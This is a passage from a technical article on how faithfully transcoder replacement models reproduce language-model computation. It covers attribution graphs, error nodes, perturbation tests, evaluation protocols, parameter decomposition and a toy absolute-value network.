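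The 50% comes from deliberately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from a public text collection and kept only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens. Top-1 agreement can also exaggerate a difference. If the original model gives 35% to one token and 33% to another, a tiny error can reverse their order. Even so, replacement layers with an average error of 11.5% changed the model's top prediction on half of these prompts, which nobody could have predicted from the error alone.

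### How errors build up

Let r_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer ℓ reads in the original model, r̂_ℓ the same vector in the replacement model, and d_ℓ the difference between them. For PLTs, and leaving attention aside, the difference one layer later is

$$d_{\ell+1} = d_\ell + \big[\text{TC}(\hat r_\ell) - \text{TC}(r_\ell)\big] + \big[\text{TC}(r_\ell) - \text{MLP}(r_\ell)\big]$$

The last bracket is the layer's own error on a clean input, which reconstruction error measures. The term d_ℓ is the error from lower layers, carried forward by the residual stream. The middle bracket is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the altered input, and it can enlarge the inherited error or cancel part of it. Two transcoders with equal reconstruction errors can differ greatly in this change.

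A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose each layer adds one unit of new error and multiplies the inherited error by a fixed factor *a*. After L layers the total is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{L-1} = \frac{a^L - 1}{a - 1}$$

if all the errors point in the same direction. If they are at right angles to each other, their squares add up instead, and the total is much smaller. For 18 layers:

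| Factor *a* | Errors in the same direction | Errors at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 128 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Each layer adds the same amount of new error in every row, yet the total in the first column varies 26-fold. At a factor of 1.2, the first layer's unit of error grows to 22 units by the last layer, while at 0.8 it shrinks to about 0.02. An average over layers counts early and late errors equally, although their effects on the output can be very different.

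No real model has a single factor. In 18L, as in many language models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size before using it. An error that no layer amplifies therefore matters less as the stream grows. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers still need, so an error in the same direction as that information is likely to survive. An error can also change which tokens an attention head draws on, and so spread to other positions.

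A CLT should be less affected by this than PLTs are. Its features in the first replaced layer receive exact inputs, so their contributions to later layers contain no inherited error. With PLTs, the same information may have to pass through a new transcoder at every layer. But CLT features in later layers receive altered inputs, and an error in one of them enters several later outputs at once.

### The local replacement model

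A replacement that often gives a different answer from the original is a poor guide to how the original reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a *local replacement model*, which is valid for a single prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) and its normalisation denominators (the sizes by which the layers divide their inputs).
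2. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at the recorded values.
3. They substitute the CLT's prediction ŷ for each MLP output *y*.
4. At every layer and token they add a constant vector *e* = *y* − ŷ, called an error node.

The only nonlinear step left is the features' activation function. A feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). Each contribution is one edge in an *attribution graph*, which runs from the embeddings through the features to the logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the error terms are unique to each input.

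The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for. The first replaced layer receives the same input as in the original, and its corrected output is ŷ + (*y* − ŷ) = *y*. The next layer therefore also receives the original input, and so on up to the logits. This holds however far ŷ is from *y*. Even a CLT that returned zeros everywhere would match the original exactly, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output in full. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

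For example, suppose an original layer computes 2*x* and its replacement computes *x*². At *x* = 3 the original gives 6 and the replacement gives 9, so the error node is −3 and the corrected replacement also gives 6. If *x* increases to 3.1 and the error node stays at −3, the original's output rises by 0.2 to 6.2, but the corrected replacement's output rises by 0.61 to 6.61.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison is a little generous, since even a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, and an error node guarantees only the value. Predicting how the original would react to a change requires the slope, and in the example the slopes are 2 and 6.

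Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku refuses to write a macro that steals passwords, where the request is disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace where the refusal came from. A CLT trained mostly on normal text probably does badly on such a prompt, and an average error over normal text would not show this.

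Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits part of the computation, and it would do so even with a perfect CLT. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues need another measure of how much the CLT contributes. They calculate how much of the influence in the graph comes from features and how much from error nodes. They first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence between all pairs of nodes along paths of any length is

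$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They derive two scores from this. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on how to divide active features among layers, defines both concisely. The *replacement score* is the share of the embeddings' influence on the logit that passes only through non-error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the logit.

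Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% from an embedding and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, because each node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four such links in a row, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.41. Longer paths lower the replacement score even if the share of input from error nodes is the same at every step.

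This seems to explain most of the difference between CLTs and PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for an example prompt, using 18L and 10 million features of each kind. For a different prompt, they give the average path length from embeddings to logits. Raising completeness to the power of the path length comes close to the replacement score:

| | Completeness | Average path length (other prompt) | Completeness to the power of path length | Replacement score |
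|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The calculation is rough, since it mixes two prompts and assumes every path has the average length. But completeness is almost equal, which suggests that the CLT's advantage on this prompt comes almost entirely from its shorter paths, not from more accurate steps. CLTs also score better on average over a larger set of prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. When they compare the two at equal training compute, to account for the CLT's extra decoder weights, they judge CLTs better on some measures and only comparable on others.

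Shorter paths are an advantage only if the original model doesn't take the extra steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the CLT collapses into features in layer 1. The PLT graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. Training favors CLTs that skip steps, so a high replacement score may partly reflect skipped steps.

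Taking absolute values also lets a replacement raise its scores by using more features that partly cancel out. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to a node and the error node contributes +1. The total is 2, and half of it comes from the error. In absolute values, the features account for 9 out of 10, so the node counts as 90% explained. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a result consistent with this. Of the four designs it compares, transcoders with JumpReLU, a ReLU that also removes small positive values, had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to their having 452 active features per token, against 360 for the winning design, because more active features give influence more paths through the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that, in the limit, a graph built from all the neurons of the original MLPs has a replacement score of 1.0. These scores,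 like reconstruction error, therefore need to be reported with an L0.

Cancellation may also help explain the results of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, its CLTs have explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95. They miss 20% to 30% of the variance, but error nodes supply only about 5% of the weighted input in the graphs.

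The scores also depend on which nodes count as errors. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes that their default setting keeps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is stricter and credits only features in its named groups.

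### Perturbation tests

Testing whether the original model works as the graph suggests requires changing part of the model and observing the effect. Ameisen and colleagues did this at three levels of detail.

In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues change groups of related features in the original model, usually by setting each activation to the negative of its normal value. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91, while the same pattern would have given an answer ending in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6. The experiment supports the idea of separate pathways but doesn't confirm the details. These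 tests are also lenient, because the researchers typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

In a broader test, Anthropic's researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, in the original model. Holding the MLP outputs fixed over a short range of layers, they measured how much the features in later layers changed. They compared the size of each change with the influence the graph assigns to that pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. In a similar test on the model's output, a feature's influence on the logit predicted the KL divergence after switching it off better than its activation or direct edges did.

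The 0.72 is encouraging, but some of the agreement comes from the setup. Influence has no sign, so the test can't detect cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually inhibits. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that with frozen attention, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both follow from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are a better test.

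The most general test compares the local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturb both in the same way at a single token, by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, or changing the activation of a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last the most realistic, because random vectors may point in directions the model hardly uses, and the replacement is most sensitive to the encoder directions. They freeze attention in both models and hold the error nodes constant, so the two agree perfectly without a perturbation. At each later layer, they subtract the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compare the resulting vectors between the two models.

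If *u* is the change in the original, *v* the change in the replacement, *c* the cosine of the angle between them, and *r* the ratio of their lengths |*v*|/|*u*|, then

$$\frac{\lVert v - u \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

One layer after the change, the cosine was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. For a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths (*r* = 1), the formula gives an error of exactly 0.4, so the two reported averages are consistent with changes of about the right size in a somewhat wrong direction.

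Agreement gets worse with every further layer. The direction of the replacement's change deteriorates gradually, but its size can be far off. If the cosine were still 0.8 but the replacement's change were three times too long, the normalised error would be 5.2, or 520%. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are responsible. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also increases the denominators, which limits the change's effect. In the local replacement model, the denominators stay fixed, so this limit is missing. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the freezing and would remain even with perfect transcoders. Freezing the denominators in the original as well, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention, would separate the effect of freezing from the transcoders' errors.

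On these tests, a better reconstruction didn't bring the replacement's responses closer to the original's. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction errors but were no better at predicting the direction of a change. The largest were slightly worse, and their errors in its size were also larger. PLTs had similar cosines to CLTs and a lower normalised error one layer after the change, although errors in the largest PLTs grew slightly faster over several layers.

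Ameisen and colleagues similarly write in their discussion of limitations that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original MLPs and fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hoped that varied training data and the need to match every layer would make this less likely, but they relied on perturbations to check.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

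Researchers can also check mechanism by training a CLT on a model with a skill they already partly understand. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with GPT-2 small and the year-comparison task from the previous section. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features and an L0 of 79. The article reports 59% token accuracy, which it describes as consistent with *Circuit Tracing*, but gives no reconstruction error.

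Goodfire built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected its most influential features. It then measured how each feature affects the scores of all possible end years as the start year varies. Many of the features clearly relate to comparing numbers. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 tends to fire on the larger years in a series of dates. But the years it promotes hardly depend on the start year, so it can favour 62 after a start year of 90. Another feature contributes only when the start year is 11, like an entry in a lookup table. One influential feature even promotes small numbers.

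The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found in the original model depend more systematically on the start year, so the CLT may divide the computation differently from the original. But Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many, and Goodfire suggests that more prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. Goodfire's method also scores each feature in isolation, summing its outputs to later layers, so it misses interactions between features. The result casts some doubt on the CLT's faithfulness but is not conclusive.

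### Image generators and protein models

The table lists the layers' error next to a result for the whole model. The scores in the last row come from graphs that include error nodes, so they don't show how well the replacement would run on its own.

| CLT | Layer error | L0 | Whole-model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, Ameisen and colleagues | 11.5%, divisor not named | 88 | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts |
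| GPT-2 small, Goodfire | Not reported | 79 | 59% token accuracy |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, *CLT-Forge* | FVU of 20–30% | "Low" | Replacement score 0.8, completeness 0.95 |

*DifFRACT* also applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator with 57 blocks. The first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image. The case studies replace both MLPs in the first 16 blocks with per-layer transcoders, 32 in total, and keep the original MLPs in the other 41 blocks. The graphs explain the input to one chosen feature instead of a whole image. Earlier features account for 46% of the input when the chosen feature is on the image side and 84% when it is on the text side. Error nodes account for 30% on the image side, but not all of this is reconstruction error, because the error nodes here also include parts of the graph that the procedure left unexplored.

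To test a graph, *DifFRACT* changes a few features and looks at the finished image. Only the MLPs that contain those features run through their transcoders, so errors have little chance to build up. In one experiment, the aim was to make the model draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. Suppressing four features chosen with the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Choosing companion features that tend to be active with the target feature gave 76.7%, which is not significantly different, but destroyed the object more often (21.7% of images against 13.8%). The graphs were therefore useful for finding features to change, but they could be useful for this even if the 32 transcoders together were a poor replacement for all the MLPs.

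In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on a six-layer version of ESM2, a model that processes amino acid sequences the way a language model processes text. They used the output of the last MLP to classify whether a protein belongs to a given family, and measured accuracy by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.92, the CLT 0.82, and PLTs with the same number of active features 0.50. The CLT's advantage over the PLTs was much smaller when predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, where the correlations were 0.50 for the original model, 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for the PLTs.

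In these tests Tsui and colleagues kept the original model's attention outputs, so errors could build up only through the MLPs. When they also computed attention from the reconstructed residual stream, performance dropped substantially, which they attribute to compounding errors. The 0.82 therefore doesn't describe a complete replacement, as the 50% for 18L does. Supplying the original attention outputs is a reasonable way to study the MLPs alone, but it removes one of the main ways small errors grow.

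Their results also show why a task score is a weak test of faithfulness. On protein families where ESM2 did badly, averaging an F1 of 0.39, small circuits taken from the CLT averaged 0.43. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. That may be useful to a biologist, but a replacement that does better than the original is not computing the same thing. Image classification scores have the same weakness as a test of CLTs in vision transformers, because a replacement can classify every image correctly while its outputs, and the steps that lead to them, differ from the original's.

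## Three ways to feed a replacement model: tests on a 67-million-parameter model

Tsui and colleagues' protein results depended on whether attention ran on the original activations or on reconstructed ones. Replacement MLPs involve a similar choice, since each can receive either the original model's activations or activations altered by earlier replacements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to test faithfulness. The paper, whose core team mostly works at Goodfire, also proposes splitting up the model's own weights as a rival method to transcoders. The model they tested has four layers, 67 million parameters, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Its cross-entropy on ordinary text is 2.71 nats.

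### The three protocols

In the *single-layer* protocol, the researcher replaces one MLP at a time and averages the rise in loss over the layers. The *clean-input* protocol replaces all the MLPs but gives each replacement the activations that the original model computed on the same text, so the original model must also run. The *error-propagating* protocol also replaces all the MLPs, but each replacement receives the residual stream that includes the outputs of the earlier replacements. Only this last protocol tests a replacement model that runs on its own, as Anthropic's 18L did in the 50% test.

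If r_ℓ is the original input to the MLP in layer ℓ, r̂_ℓ the altered input, and T_ℓ the replacement, the protocols differ as follows:

| Protocol | MLPs replaced | What a replacement adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | T_ℓ(r_ℓ) |
| Clean-input | All | T_ℓ(r_ℓ) |
| Error-propagating | All | T_ℓ(r̂_ℓ) |

If every replacement copied its MLP exactly, the first would add the correct vector, so the second would receive its original input, and so on up to the output. The loss would then stay the same under all three protocols. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat a large difference in loss between the protocols as a sign that the replacement is not mechanistically faithful.

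Errors tend to build up from layer to layer, so an imperfect replacement will usually do worst under the error-propagating protocol. The opposite result is much more informative, because accumulated error can't explain why a replacement would predict worse on the original model's activations than on altered ones.

Equal scores under the clean-input and error-propagating protocols don't prove faithfulness either. Replacement layers that always return their average outputs score exactly the same under both, because they ignore their inputs and compute nothing.

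### Training on layer outputs and training on predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues first trained PLTs and CLTs in the usual way, on the squared error at each layer. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. With all four MLPs replaced, their own method raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. They plot this result but don't give exact values. They concede that the comparison is arguably unfair, because their method trains on the model's predictions while these transcoders train on layer outputs.

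To remove this difference, they trained new transcoders *end to end*, on the KL divergence of the final predictions, as others had done with SAEs. The average number of active features per layer, *k*, was 8, 16 or 32. They trained some PLTs and CLTs with clean inputs and others with error-propagating inputs, and they also trained PLTs one layer at a time. They then evaluated each of them under all three protocols. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, for the PLTs:

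| PLTs trained with | Same protocol as in training | A different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best (*k* = 32) | 2.9–3.5 with error-propagating inputs |
| Error-propagating inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer replaced | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |

CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues report a gap of a factor of 3 to 20 between matched and mismatched protocols. A rise of 0.18 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by 1.2, and a rise of 3.5 nats divides it by 33.

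Even the best clean-input PLTs, which raise the loss by 0.18 nats to 2.89, leave the model with a loss that the original had reached between about 12% and 27% of the way through its training. Bushnaq and colleagues call this share *pretraining compute recovered*. The range comes from two known points, since the original model passed 2.94 nats after about 12% of its training and 2.84 nats after about 27%.

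The second row of the table shows that PLTs trained on altered inputs did at least five times as much damage when they received the correct inputs. They must have learned to correct for the errors of the PLTs below them, so when the input doesn't contain those errors, the correction introduces a new one.

Unfamiliar inputs alone don't explain the loss of about 3 nats in the first row. Those PLTs were trained only on clean inputs, so some failure on altered ones was likely. But the PLTs trained one layer at a time weren't trained on altered inputs either, and they lost less than 1 nat when all four ran together. A likely reason for the larger loss is that PLTs trained together on clean inputs also divide the computation among themselves, which moves their outputs further from the original MLPs' outputs.

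The tests under different protocols cover only transcoders trained on KL. Most researchers train transcoders on squared error, which doesn't reward this kind of compensation, because each layer's loss depends only on how well it matches the original MLP's output at that layer. Transcoders trained this way would probably behave more like the PLTs in the last row, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report testing them under these protocols.

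### How correct predictions can hide wrong layers

A model with two MLPs and a single number in its residual stream is enough to show the compensation. Suppose each original MLP returns its input unchanged. An initial value of 6 becomes 6 + 6 = 12 after the first MLP and 12 + 12 = 24 after the second.

Now let the first replacement return half its input and the second return five thirds of its input. With error-propagating inputs, the first adds 3 and brings the stream to 9. The second adds 15 and brings it to 24, which is exactly right. The other protocols give different results:

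| Test | Calculation | Output (correct: 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 6 + 3 + 15 | 24 |
| Clean-input | 6 + 3 + 20 | 29 |
| Only the first MLP replaced | 9 + 9 | 18 |
| Only the second MLP replaced | 12 + 20 | 32 |

The same happens for any starting value, so end-to-end training in this protocol would have no error to reduce. But on the original inputs, the first replacement returns 3 instead of 6, and the second returns 20 instead of 12. Measuring reconstruction error would have shown that both layers are wrong, with squared errors of 9 and 64.

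Training on predictions thus drops the requirement that each replacement compute what its own MLP computes. This is reasonable if the goal is only a sparse model with good predictions, but it is a serious problem for circuit tracing, because a feature in layer 2 may exist only to correct a mistake that the layer 1 replacement makes and the original model does not.

End-to-end training also seems to make the features less interpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the intruder. The model did worse on features trained end to end than on the parts found by the researchers' own method. It did about as well on features trained on squared error as on those parts.

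The features also become less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from five random starting points and matched each feature with its most similar counterpart from another run. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.81 for PLTs trained on squared error and 0.44 for PLTs trained on KL. For CLTs, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35. This makes sense if there are many ways to divide the computation between layers that lead to equally good predictions. But the PLTs in this comparison were trained one layer at a time, with no other replacements to compensate for, so a single layer must also have considerable freedom when only the final prediction counts. This is presumably because later layers are insensitive to some of the differences in its output.

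### Splitting up the weights

The alternative is *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). Instead of training a new layer, VPD divides the original weight matrices into simple parts and asks which of them the model needs on a given token. It writes each matrix W as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part, or *subcomponent*, reads one direction of its input, *v*, and writes in one direction, *u*. The matrix Δ holds whatever the parts miss, so the parts and Δ always sum to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method of this kind, notes that a transcoder with a finite number of features always leaves some reconstruction error.

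Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 matrices in the four layers, including those in attention. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. An average of 205 are needed per token. A separate network determines which ones by giving every part a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each token, where 0 means that removing the part should make no difference.

The parts then have to pass a removal test. VPD multiplies each part by a number

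$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, depending on r. If W′(r) stands for the resulting weights and f for the model's output on a text *x*, the requirement is

$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every choice of } r$$

VPD is based on a definition of mechanistic faithfulness in which any set of parts that includes the causally important ones must be enough to produce the original output. This is a different criterion from whether a replacement responds to perturbations as the original does, or whether the two generalise in the same way.

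The condition "for every choice" matters when parts cancel out. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 5 and −5 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 3, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts at once would classify both as unneeded. Removing only one of them gives 8 or −2. Under the stricter definition, both are causally important, because the original model uses them.

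Bushnaq and colleagues use a more extreme example to show what the weaker test allows. In it, a decomposition has a separate part for every text in the dataset, chosen to give the right output for that text by itself. Every output would be correct with all the other parts removed, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. It would fail the stricter test because the parts made for other texts would spoil the output if they were left in.

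No one can try every combination, so VPD trains on some random values of r and on others that an adversary chooses by gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence from the original predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, it could later find removals that made the predictions worse than random ones.

VPD therefore also trains on predictions, like the brittle transcoders. Two things seem to protect it. It can only weaken or remove pieces of the original matrices, and training does this to a different random selection of matrices at each step. Because the errors keep changing, no part can learn to depend on a particular error elsewhere.

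The protocols can be used to compare VPD with transcoders, but the removal test can't. A transcoder passes the removal test automatically because its inactive features have zero activation, so removing them changes nothing. The test is harder for VPD to pass because a part with zero importance can still produce a large output when it is left in.

### VPD against the transcoders

When VPD keeps every part with an importance above zero, the loss rises by about 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. Transcoders trained end to end often do better under the protocol they trained with. For example, the loss rises by only 0.23 nats for clean-input PLTs with *k* = 16. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since VPD can't improve its score by compensating for a known pattern of errors.

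The stability is impressive next to a jump from 0.18 to about 3 nats, but slightly odd. Replacing one MLP with its VPD version raises the loss by at least 0.32 nats, and replacing all four raises it by at most 0.42. If the errors of the four layers added up, one layer would account for about a quarter of the total. On single layers, VPD is also clearly less accurate than PLTs trained for that purpose, which raise the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats. Another evaluation by Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same rule to all 24 matrices and found a rise of only 0.23 nats, even though it replaced attention as well, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way.

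The network that assigns importance may partly explain the stability. It normally reads the original model's activations. If the error-propagating test used it this way, VPD chose its parts based on unaltered activations even while its layers processed altered inputs. A transcoder in the same test has to choose its features from the altered input.

This network also reads the activations from every layer and from both earlier and later tokens, while a transcoder's encoder reads only one layer's input at one token. By its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. In principle, its choice of parts could carry information about the right prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training directly on these choices would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial without explaining more of the model. The random and adversarial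 removals make it harder for the network to pass information this way because they keep putting unneeded parts back in.

VPD's own removal test gives mixed results. The KL divergence depends on how many steps the adversary has to search for a harmful combination:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

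For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a KL of about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. So with enough search, removing only parts that VPD labels as unneeded can destroy the model's predictions, which means that VPD does not satisfy its own definition when that definition is read literally.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that passing the test completely would be too much to ask. Suppose 100 unneeded parts each add a little noise, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels out, but an adversary that removes all the negative parts shifts the output by 5. Few people would say the model uses those 100 parts. The argument is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure. In this evaluation the adversary had to use the same removals on 128 texts at once, so that it couldn't exploit noise peculiar to one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect that much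 greater robustness is possible, and say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough.

VPD also reconstructs hidden activations poorly. Its squared error, given without a divisor, is 0.41 with random removals, and adding this error to the training loss lowers it to 0.33. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider a lower error desirable in itself, because a perfect reconstruction would also reproduce noise that doesn't affect the predictions.

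### How fair the comparison is

The team that developed VPD also trained the transcoders they compared it with, but on less data. Each transcoder was trained on 500 million tokens. VPD was trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, which comes to about 13 billion tokens, or 26 times as many. The transcoders were probably not badly undertrained, since Dunefsky and colleagues used only 60 million tokens for theirs, but more training might have changed the size of the gaps.

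Sparsity is even harder to equalise because an active unit differs between methods. A PLT feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 768 numbers. A CLT feature in the first layer has one encoder vector and four decoder vectors. A VPD part of an MLP matrix has one vector of 768 numbers and one of 3,072, and each MLP has two such matrices.

| Unit | Numbers per unit |
|---|---|
| PLT feature | 1,536 |
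| CLT feature in the first layer | 3,840 |
| VPD part of an MLP matrix | 3,840 |

If the 205 parts that VPD needs on an average token were spread evenly over the 24 matrices, each matrix would have about 8.5. VPD is sparser than a PLT with *k* = 16 by this count, but the two matrices of one MLP would use about 66,000 numbers, compared with 25,000 for that PLT and 49,000 for one with *k* = 32. Bushnaq and colleagues addressed this in their first comparison by measuring sparsity in three ways, including total active parameters, and VPD did better than transcoders trained on squared error on all three. For the transcoders trained on KL, they plot the loss only against the number of active units per layer or matrix.

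These differences affect the ranking of VPD and transcoders much more than they affect the evidence against end-to-end training. The same PLTs, with the same training and sparsity, went from 0.32 to at least 1.6 nats when only their inputs changed. The announcement *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes VPD's results against transcoders as only "somewhat" favourable.

The model's small size limits both findings. Errors can build up only a little across four layers, and a deeper model would give transcoders more opportunities to compensate for each other. It would also give VPD's adversary more ways to combine removals, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that deeper models may need more adversarial steps in training. In a discussion under the announcement, one of the researchers says VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used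 all of them on every token.

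## The absolute-value network: low error through a memorised input

Training each transcoder on the squared error at its own layer doesn't reward the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found in end-to-end transcoders, but a transcoder trained this way can still produce the right output through a different computation from the original MLP's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network so small that its mechanism is completely known. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, asks readers to treat the note like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting and to place little confidence in any of its claims.

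Olah's concern applies more to transcoders than to SAEs. If an SAE's features are readable and add up to the activation vector, they are a valid description of it. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can have readable features and low error and still mislead about that computation. Olah admits underappreciating how big a change this was when the field adopted transcoders in 2024.

### One repeated input

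The original layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. In the sparse training inputs, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The probability that a coordinate is nonzero is a setting called the density.

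A transcoder trained on these inputs learned features that matched the original neurons almost exactly. To show this, Olah listed features that the transcoder might learn, computed what each would contribute to the output on many inputs, and expressed each learned feature as a sparse combination of the listed ones, with only a small residual. The training used the tanh sparsity penalty because the ordinary penalty on the sum of activations produced duplicate features.

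Olah then changed only the training data. A fixed share of the inputs became copies of a single point,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The original layer has no special treatment for *p*. But when 5% of the inputs were copies of it, the transcoder learned a feature that does:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here *s* is a scale and *b* is a threshold. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature* because it detects *p* and writes *p*. The encoder vectors of the features for the first three positive coordinates also rotated, so those features no longer responded to *p*.

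A datapoint feature is correct if the original model has also memorised the input, as language models probably do with some texts. In the toy example, the original model has memorised nothing, so the feature must come from the transcoder's own training. The two cases would be much harder to tell apart in a real model. A real model's MLPs certainly receive some inputs more than once, because when a model processes text from left to right, two texts with the same opening words produce identical MLP inputs on those words.

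### Why memorising the input lowers the loss

On *p*, the faithful solution needs three active features, one for each nonzero coordinate. The datapoint feature gives the same output on its own. If every active feature costs λ₁, and *p* makes up a share *f* of the training data, then memorising it lowers the average penalty by

$$f \times (3 - 1) \times \lambda_1 = 2 f \lambda_1$$

At 5% repetition, this is a tenth of the sparsity penalty for one active feature. Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determines whether datapoint features form. The formula also suggests why, since there is no penalty to reduce if its strength is zero, and the reduction happens too rarely to matter without repetition.

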